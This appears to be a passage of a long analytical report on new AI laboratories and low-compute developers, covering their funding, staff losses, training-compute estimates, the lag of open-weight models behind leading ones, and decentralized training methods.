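Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning a system well beyond human ability. Citing The Economist, Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that SSI raised $1 billion in its first four months, later reached a valuation of $32 billion, and then received $5 billion from Nvidia, bringing its total funding to $8 billion. SSI has mainly used Google's chips and has not said how many.

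Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that SSI's disadvantage is smaller than it looks. He argued that the large laboratories spend much of their money on serving users, sales staff and research into product features, which leaves them a budget for basic research not so different from SSI's. Anthropic's prospectus makes this hard to accept now, because at the company's early-2026 rate of spending on research computing, SSI's entire $8 billion would last about eight months. Some of Anthropic's spending certainly goes to product work, but nearly all of it would have to for Sutskever's comparison to hold.

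Thinking Machines is the other large group from OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with several senior colleagues, including John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng. Others on the team had worked at Google, Meta and Mistral. In July it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, before it had a product, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025). In October it released Tinker, a service researchers use to adapt open-weight models.

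Its first model of its own, Inkling, came out on 15 July 2026, and it is the best evidence so far of what this generation of laboratories can build. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for any one piece of text, and 45 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a short piece of text, or the equivalent in image or sound). A common rule of thumb turns this into compute:

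training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.1×10^10) × (4.5×10^13) ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The factor of six counts two operations per parameter for the forward pass through the network and four for the backward pass used to adjust it. The result leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. On this estimate, Inkling's main training run was about half the size of GPT-4's and a thirty-sixth the size of Grok 3's.

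The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that the company called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company offered it as a good base for customers to adapt, and would earn its money from Tinker. Thinking Machines also used Kimi 2.5, another developer's open model, to generate some of the early data for the later stages of training.

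In March 2026 Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia to deploy a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of systems, which is about 23 times the capacity of Mistral's data centre near Paris. At the roughly $19 million per megawatt that Mistral's loan implies, a gigawatt would cost $19 billion, and the loan may not have covered everything. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion. The agreement gives it a good place in Nvidia's queue, but somebody still has to pay for the chips. Inkling ran entirely on the previous generation.

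Other founders have chosen aims further from those of the large laboratories. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, started Reflection in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train large open-weight models in America that could compete with Chinese ones, which makes it the closest of these companies to a conventional challenger. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human text. According to press reports in early 2026, he was raising about $1 billion.

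Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised a similar sum for AMI Labs in March 2026. He has long argued that predicting text is the wrong route to intelligence, and AMI works on models that learn how the physical world behaves. Flapping Airplanes, whose founders did not come from a leading lab, wants to train models with much less data and compute. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion later in the year, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Asher Spector, one of its founders, thinks getting even 10 per cent more out of each chip would be worth a great deal. If Flapping Airplanes succeeds, its methods would help a group short of chips, but it plans to sell those methods, and the companies with the most chips would gain the most from buying them.

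Two more groups want to automate AI research. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year there, and founded Mirendil. In June 2026 it raised $200 million to build a system that designs experiments, runs them and evaluates the results for customers who have no machine-learning team (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Less than five months later it raised another $1 billion. In *Mirendil's $1 Billion Series A*, Chen interprets this as a bet on small teams doing frontier research with agents.

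Discovery Loop came out of Google on 5 August 2026. Its founders are Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that in its first weeks the team wrote its own systems for tracking code changes, storing files across servers and scheduling work among them. Losing an employer's code therefore need not delay a group like this for long, but few other groups have people like Dean and Ghemawat, who designed some of the best-known systems of this kind. Dean also says that each member of the team is at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but he published no data to support this.

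| Laboratory | Founders came from | Money raised | Compute | Released | Aimed at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (2023) | DeepMind, Meta | about €5.4 billion, plus a loan | 3,800 chips for Large 4; 13,800 more on order | Open-weight models since 2023 | Yes at first; later also low cost and data control |
| Inflection (2022) | DeepMind | about $1.5 billion | 22,000 H100s planned | Pi; Inflection-2.5 | Yes |
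| Adept (2022) | Google, OpenAI | about $415 million | Not published | Small models, agents | At first |
| Character.AI (2021) | Google | about $190 million | Not published | Chatbot | At first |
| SSI (2024) | Mostly OpenAI | $8 billion | Google chips, number not published | No model | Yes, without intermediate products |
| Reflection (2024) | DeepMind | over $2 billion | Not published | Open model promised in 2025 | Yes, among open models |
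| Thinking Machines (2025) | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion | 1.1×10^25 FLOP for Inkling (estimate); 1 gigawatt agreed | Tinker, Inkling | Not with Inkling |
| Ineffable (2026) | DeepMind | about $1 billion (press reports) | Not published | No model | By another method |
| AMI (2026) | Meta | about $1 billion | Not published | No product at its funding | By another method |
| Mirendil (2026) | Anthropic | $1.2 billion | Not published | No product in June 2026 | No, sells automated research |
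| Flapping Airplanes (2026) | Outside the leading laboratories | about $1.2 billion | Not published | No product | No, cheaper training |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | Google | $1.2 billion | Not published | Early results, to a few companies | Not stated |

The compute column is mostly empty. The money a lab can raise or borrow gives a rough upper limit on its compute, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the lab has.

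### How many there are

The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, according to Singh. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, found 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion invested since 2024. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) carries the Leonis report in Chinese. Ámbito cites the investment blog VC Cafe, which lists ten laboratories with about $11.6 billion in their latest large rounds.

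The two longer counts differ almost entirely in scope. Both give an average of about $790 million per laboratory, but Leonis counted more companies. It included makers of robots, developers of drugs and materials, and firms in China and Europe, as well as money that older companies such as Mistral have received since 2024. The Economist counted only recently founded companies. Companies also use the word "lab" freely, which makes it harder to decide which ones to count. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) called itself a frontier AI lab when it launched with $35 million to design computer chips.

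The smaller count is more relevant to whether departing researchers could rebuild frontier capability, but it still overstates the typical group's funding, because SSI alone accounts for more than a third of The Economist's total. The other 28 laboratories have a little over $500 million each on average, which would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's research computing.

Only 16 of the 119 laboratories on Leonis's list disclose any revenue. Nearly all their money comes from investors, and Leonis thinks these investors value the labs largely by who the founders are, who else has joined and how eager other investors seem. At the end of 2025, Thinking Machines sought but did not get a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its last one, when it had little new to show the public.

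### Too few chips, other aims or lost staff

Lack of compute explains Mistral's case best, though it partly explains the others too. Mistral's final training runs grew from something like 10^25 FLOP in early 2024 to perhaps 3×10^25 in 2026, while the leaders' grew at least twentyfold within the first of those years. Thinking Machines trained Inkling with about as much compute as Mistral used for Large 3 and got a model in the same class. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia gives established laboratories priority because they buy so many chips, and that younger ones may struggle to get as many as they want even when they can pay. The difficulty of getting chips may be easing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, relaying The Information in December 2026, reports falling rental prices for chips, which Amit Jain, the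 chief executive of the video-model company Luma AI, called a "welcome correction" for neolabs.

Two cases suggest that compute is not the whole explanation. Some Chinese developers with restricted access to chips have built better open models than Mistral's. Inflection had a cluster many times the size of Mistral's and still gave up, because it had no way to pay for what came next. A young lab may lack steady income more than it lacks chips at any given time.

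The second possibility is that these laboratories are not trying to match the leaders. This is surely true of LeCun, who held his views for years before he left Meta. Leonis suggests the same is true of others. In its account, researchers leave when they believe in an idea more strongly than their employer does and so get less compute for it than they want. Outside investors then pay for the experiment directly. People who leave for that reason have already decided to do something other than match the leaders.

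Investors also push founders toward cheaper plans. Leonis gives the example of a laboratory worth $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it ends up worth $100 billion, today's investors make about two and a half times their money. A laboratory worth $1 billion that needs $300 million more would return about 87 times if it reached the same value. An investor who wants high returns should therefore prefer founders with cheaper plans, and founders can see that. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* presents Flapping Airplanes as an answer to the industry's habit of scaling at all costs.

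A company short of chips has good reason to present modest aims as a choice. Mistral is a useful test because its aims have changed with its resources. Heise's *Mistral AI* describes how, in April 2026, the company offered Medium 3.5 mainly to customers who cared more about European control of data, low prices and running the model themselves than about benchmark scores. Five months later, Mistral had €3 billion and was promising to make open-weight AI "the technology frontier". Such promises are standard in funding announcements, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Mistral would have aimed higher earlier if it could have afforded to.

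Losing staff has also hurt these labs, Thinking Machines most of all. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who was also on the founding team, returned to OpenAI within a single week. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct, and OpenAI said it did not share her concerns. Weng left later in the year, saying that the work of a co-founder was affecting her health, and The Information reported that she too was returning to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. SSI lost Gross, its chief executive, to Meta in 2025.

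Kahn and Goldman attribute most of this to pay. A neolab can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but Meta, Google and OpenAI can offer cash and shares that are easier to sell. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". They also mention frustration about where the company's products were heading, though the same researcher thought this had been settled. Axios adds that top researchers care about access to compute and influence over what a company builds. If so, a shortage of compute causes some of the departures, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

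The departures did not stop Thinking Machines from training a model. It had about 200 staff when it released Inkling, six months after Zoph and Metz left. The departures may well have delayed Inkling or made it worse, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would not have matched the frontier in July 2026 whoever had led it. A shortage of compute, and of income to buy it, therefore looks like the main reason the groups that tried to build a leading general model fell short, though staff losses added to the problem. AMI, Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil have not really been tested on whether they could match the leaders.

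Most of the later labs are also young. Anthropic took 38 months to reach the frontier and xAI took 23. In December 2026, SSI was 30 months old, Thinking Machines was 22 months old, and most of the others were less than a year old. SSI could in principle have something remarkable that it hasn't shown anyone, since it has always said it may release nothing until it succeeds.

### Whether departing researchers would regroup

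People who have debated closing the leading laboratories disagree about whether their staff would found new ones. Sceptics say that good researchers can't necessarily lead a company. Many of the staff would be effective inside an organisation with a clear plan but would never start one, and those who did would start many small laboratories instead of one large one, each slower than the old laboratory. Raising money would also be harder, because hundreds of newly unemployed researchers would be pitching to the same investors just after a shutdown that might have made them more cautious about investing.

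Leonis's list has 284 founders, so plenty of researchers are willing to start companies. Since 2024, investors have backed founders with no product, no revenue and sometimes no clear plan. Globes describes very large first rounds as a way to lock in a small team of perhaps fifteen top researchers before a bigger company can make them an offer. The sceptics underestimated how much money a good research record would attract.

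They were right, though, that the researchers would scatter. Leonis's 284 founders work at 119 laboratories, an average of between two and three at each. Among the laboratories in the table, former Google and DeepMind researchers separately founded Mistral, Inflection, Character.AI, Reflection, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, and these companies have never pooled a cluster. Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people could credibly lead a near-frontier training run. If they split into a hundred companies, each company has some of the skill and a small fraction of the money.

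Leadership has also been a difficulty. Gross's departure left Sutskever running SSI himself, and Thinking Machines lost its chief technology officer and lacked clear direction for a time. One reply to the sceptics is that scientists can hire negotiators and managers. Another is that the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 led to new inventions in the oil industry. But its successor companies kept its wells, refineries and pipelines, while researchers who leave a laboratory take no chips.

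Discovery Loop is probably the closest precedent for what a merger would do. On the day that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reorganised its AI division, Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role and several leaders of the Gemini models left. Four of them, who had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, immediately announced Discovery Loop. They received thousands of applications in the first 24 hours and interviewed more than 400 people in person before they had an office. A team with that much shared history can regroup very quickly, and a merger of several laboratories would probably prompt more than one such team to leave.

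They formed a 43-person company to automate experiments, not to build a new Gemini. Alphabet invested in it, which a consolidated entity might refuse to do for its own defectors.

A merger would also change the market for researchers, in ways that could both help and hurt departing groups. Much of the staff that Thinking Machines and SSI lost went to OpenAI and Meta, which were bidding against each other and against Google. If one entity employed all the leading researchers, nobody would be bidding against it, and a departing group might keep its people more easily. But the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI could take large risks partly because Microsoft, Amazon or Google would pay for the team if the company failed, and Leonis thinks this prospect still helps to support prices. With a single buyer left, investors would have less reason to put $1 billion into a group with no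 product, and researchers thinking of leaving would know they might have only one place to go back to.

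## How close have developers with little compute come by training from scratch?

Since early 2025, companies with far less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have made most of the strongest open-weight models. Several are Chinese, and American export controls stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips. A few are small American organisations. Like a departing group, they train their own models on limited hardware. Anyone can download these models, so outsiders can test them and often estimate roughly how much compute their training took. On broad tests, the best of them score about what the leaders' models scored three to six months earlier, and none has taken the lead.

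### The lag in months

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and later four months for January to May 2026.

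Epoch's test for whether an open model has caught up with an older closed one is lenient. Index scores are estimated from incomplete benchmark results, so Epoch resamples those results many times and refits the index each time. It counts the open model as level if that model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If Epoch had required a higher central score, the 2026 lag would have been six months, which is probably closer to the truth. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

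Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Release-day figures therefore understate how far behind open models are for most of the year.

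The model that governments have tested most closely is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. In 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months.

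Estimates of a single model's lag can differ by months. For GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, the American standards agency that houses CAISI estimated a lag of about four months on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch estimated six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Estimated lags on other skills are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

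### What the tests miss

Developers can train on public tests or very similar questions, which makes open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. In spring 2026, the best open models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private questions. Some of that difference may come from how the private tests were run. Private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics tests, which may have made closed models look better.

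CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the model still trailed by more on a private test than on a public one. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent against 81 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own private test, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42 against 78. Zhipu had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

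These comparisons also count from a closed model's release, so they leave out any lead the laboratories have with unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, had probably finished its first reasoning model, o1, some time before announcing it.

Benchmark scores only loosely indicate whether people can use a model for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. If they are right, open models became more useful between early 2025 and mid-2026 even though their lag, as measured by Epoch, grew slightly.

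An open licence also doesn't mean that a developer is short of compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind in 2024, on one of the largest clusters of its day. Amazon, which has more chips than almost anyone, released an open model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind. Moonshot had a much smaller lag with much less compute.

The lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* notes that Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt that index so that laboratories cannot train on most of it. The old version may therefore have hidden part of the 18-point gap. Tom's Hardware also reports that American officials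 have tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. It suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but doesn't explain who made that projection or how.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the laboratory in 2023. It published its V3 model in December 2024, along with unusually full details of how it had trained it. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb applied earlier to Inkling gives:

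6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Epoch's estimate is the same. That is less than a sixth of its figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than two years earlier.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, a figure that was widely reported in January 2025 and helped push down technology shares.

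The calculation is sound, but it covers only the official training run. DeepSeek's report said that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and assumes that DeepSeek rented the chips for exactly the hours it needed. A company that buys a cluster also pays for idle hours and failed attempts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but even a tenth of it would be nearly thirty times DeepSeek's figure.

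R1, released in January 2025, was V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek later put the cost of that stage at $294,000, which again leaves out the base model and the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4×10^24 FLOP for R1 and a guess of 4×10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute on the later stages. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks about four months after OpenAI first showed a version of o1, and if the guess is right, it took a tenth of the compute.

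DeepSeek improved a great deal over the next year without a much larger training run. Epoch estimates that training V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter more than V3, but V3.2 scores 146 on the index, up from V3's 133. Most of the gain must have come from better methods, especially reasoning training.

V4 Pro followed in April 2026. On AISI's short cyber tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the long simulated attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't Anthropic's best model even then. AISI estimated that a long attack attempt cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5. For a group with few chips, running a model efficiently matters nearly as much as training it efficiently, because chips that are serving users can't be used for research.

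### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu has worked on the same line of models for longer than almost anyone. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces its models back to March 2021. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million. Epoch estimates that training Zhipu's GLM-4.7 took 4.4×10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek's models. Zhipu skipped the main training run for GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every gain to post-training, the stages that follow the main run. GLM-5.3 became the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

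MiniMax, founded in 2021 by former staff of the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime, has also kept its published runs small. It said the reinforcement learning for its 2025 model M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost about $535,000. Artificial Analysis ranked its next model, M2, first among open-weight models when it came out that October.

Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Anthropic later disclosed a figure of $7.3 billion, which would put the other two companies' combined spending below $730 million.

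Epoch's figures allow a rough comparison of final training runs:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
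| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | December 2025 | 4.4×10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Moonshot scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute, a gap smaller than the margin of error on either score. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute. But Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and thinks xAI probably used its chips inefficiently. The Chinese developers may also have trained on the outputs of leading companies' models, in which case some of the compute behind the Chinese models was used by those companies.

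### Olmo 3 and Trinity Large

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, data and code. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 reported that going from the start of its main run to the finished reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The main run used about six trillion tokens of training data, which works out to roughly 10^24 FLOP.

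Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch. Ai2 trained it partly on stronger models' outputs, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what better methods achieved. The leading closed models at the time were much stronger than Olmo 3.

Arcee, a company of about 30 people, released a preview of Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. It put the cost at about $20 million, a more complete total than most because it includes salaries, data and the smaller models built along the way. Arcee presented the preview as comparable to Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta had released almost ten months earlier and that was some way behind the best models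 even then.

Based on its training tokens and active parameters, Trinity Large used an estimated 1.3×10^24 FLOP. An estimate from its chip count and training time, using the 10^15 operations per second per chip assumed earlier for Mistral Large 4, is 5.8×10^24 FLOP, more than four times as high. The lower estimate is more believable because models that activate few of their parameters at a time often leave chips waiting for data. For the same reason, Mistral's run may have used less compute than the estimate based on its chip count.

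A departing group with ordinary funding could afford to do what Arcee did. The average laboratory on The Economist's list, excluding Safe Superintelligence, could pay for it about 25 times. The result would be a respectable open model that is still well short of the frontier.

### Training over the internet

A group that could not assemble one large cluster might try to combine chips in many places, but communication between them would be difficult. In ordinary training, each set of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It uses the model's errors to calculate a gradient, a number for each parameter that indicates which way to adjust it. All the sets then average their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical.

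The gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second moves that in about three seconds, while an internet connection of one gigabit a second takes 19 minutes. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, chips linked by that internet connection would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo to get around this. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for several hundred steps, usually 500 in their experiments, then sends the other sites only the difference between its starting and ending parameters. The sites average these differences, apply the result as one large update, and resume training from the same updated parameters. In the example above, 500 steps take about 83 minutes and the exchange takes 19, so the chips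 would work about four-fifths of the time. Later methods reduce the idle time by compressing the differences or sending them in pieces while training continues.

In DiLoCo, the copies of the model train on different text between exchanges and diverge, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Adding sites or exchanging less often makes this worse, and the group then needs more compute to reach the same quality. Each site must also hold the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters needs dozens of top-end chips at every site, which rules out most volunteers.

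The published runs are small. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s across three continents, which took about 6×10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5×10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run. Its developers described the model as competitive with those trained with similar compute in a single data centre, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. This is technically impressive because training across scattered and changing participants lost little quality. But the best closed models of March 2026 were nearly three years ahead of Llama 2.

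Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs, which connect chips over the internet, used about a thousand times less compute than frontier runs. Comparing Covenant-72B with Grok 4 gives the same ratio. Epoch also found that compute for decentralized runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold at the frontier. At those rates decentralized runs would catch up in five years, but growth from such a small base seldom lasts that long. Decentralized training doesn't add chips, so it would mainly help a group that already had a lot of compute in scattered places and would do little for a group short of chips overall.

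### Can efficiency make up for a tenth of the compute?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch set out the case against developers with little compute catching up. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can become more efficient by finding better methods, copying the leader's, or training on the leader's outputs. But to close the gap, it has to gain more than the leader does, because a method that helps both equally leaves the leader's tenfold advantage unchanged.

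Epoch doubts that poorer laboratories find better methods faster. A shortage of chips pushes people to take risks on ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Some improvements, including the transformer, also help more at larger scale.

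Copying is quicker than inventing. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which academics nearly reproduced within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Their version scored about 80 per cent on the main measure against DeepMind's 90, with perhaps half the compute. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of o1. But a copier still has to launch its own training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. Copiers also still need experiments, and Zhipu and MiniMax spend much more on those than on final runs. The leaders can copy too, especially from open models whose makers publish their methods.

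Training on a stronger model's outputs is the only advantage that Epoch thinks clearly favours developers with less compute. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

Epoch acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It has estimates of training compute for many models, but its argument is about companies' total budgets, for which it has few figures. The American models with the largest training runs haven't always been the best. Another breakthrough like reasoning could change the conclusion, although that one came from OpenAI, a rich laboratory. Epoch also notes that Chinese companies may be aiming for cheap models and may not mind being a little behind.

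The strongest evidence on the other side is that the lag has stayed short. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), one guest said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. By the time the transcript appeared, Meta had released Llama 3.1. In Mozilla's more recent fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If compute were as decisive as Epoch thinks, a tenfold shortage might be expected to cause a lag of more than four to six months.

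Epoch replies that the compute gap has probably stayed about the same, so the lag has too. This fits the record reasonably well. Poorer developers have trailed by a fairly steady margin for more than two years, and none has led on a broad index in that time. Epoch thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and says the gap in compute could widen as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips. If the lag grew along with the compute gap, that would be good evidence for Epoch's view. If the lag stayed at four months while the leaders' compute grew much faster than their followers', Epoch would probably be wrong about how much compute matters.

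### Outsiders and former insiders

Few of these developers learned to train models at a leading laboratory. Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu. DeepSeek hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside China. Ai2 is a research institute, and Arcee's chief executive came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, spent time at Google and Meta as a doctoral student, but that was years before either company had a model like GPT-4.

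People who had worked on the leaders' current models might do better than outsiders with the same chips, and would at least waste less time. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, whereas DeepSeek took four months to release one. Anthropic also had far more compute, so skill doesn't explain the whole difference, but much of an outsider's lag may well be time spent finding out what works.

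Thinking Machines, with its staff from OpenAI, is a more direct comparison, and its results are discouraging. Its first model, Inkling, took nearly twice the compute that Epoch estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and came out almost six months later, yet it was not the strongest open model available. Moonshot had been refining its recipe for years, but whatever the former insiders knew still did not put them ahead of outsiders who had less compute. By November 2026, their smaller Inkling 2 Mini had matched one of Alibaba's small open models, at 20 points on an index where the leader scored 65.

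## Could a group build on existing models instead of training its own?

A departing group could skip pretraining, the most expensive step, by downloading an existing model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the weights of models they trained on trillions of tokens of text, so the group could use its own compute only to improve one of them. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Both methods save a great deal of compute, but they work only as long as someone else keeps training better models and lets outsiders use them.

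### Further training on an open base

The main training run produces a base model, which can continue text plausibly but is poor at working through long problems. Developers fix this partly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples. They also use reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check.

DeepSeek tested what reinforcement learning adds on its own. In DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers took the base model of V3 and gave it no worked examples at all. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the training scored each answer against the other answers to the same question:

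score = (the answer's reward − the average reward of the 16) ÷ the standard deviation of the 16

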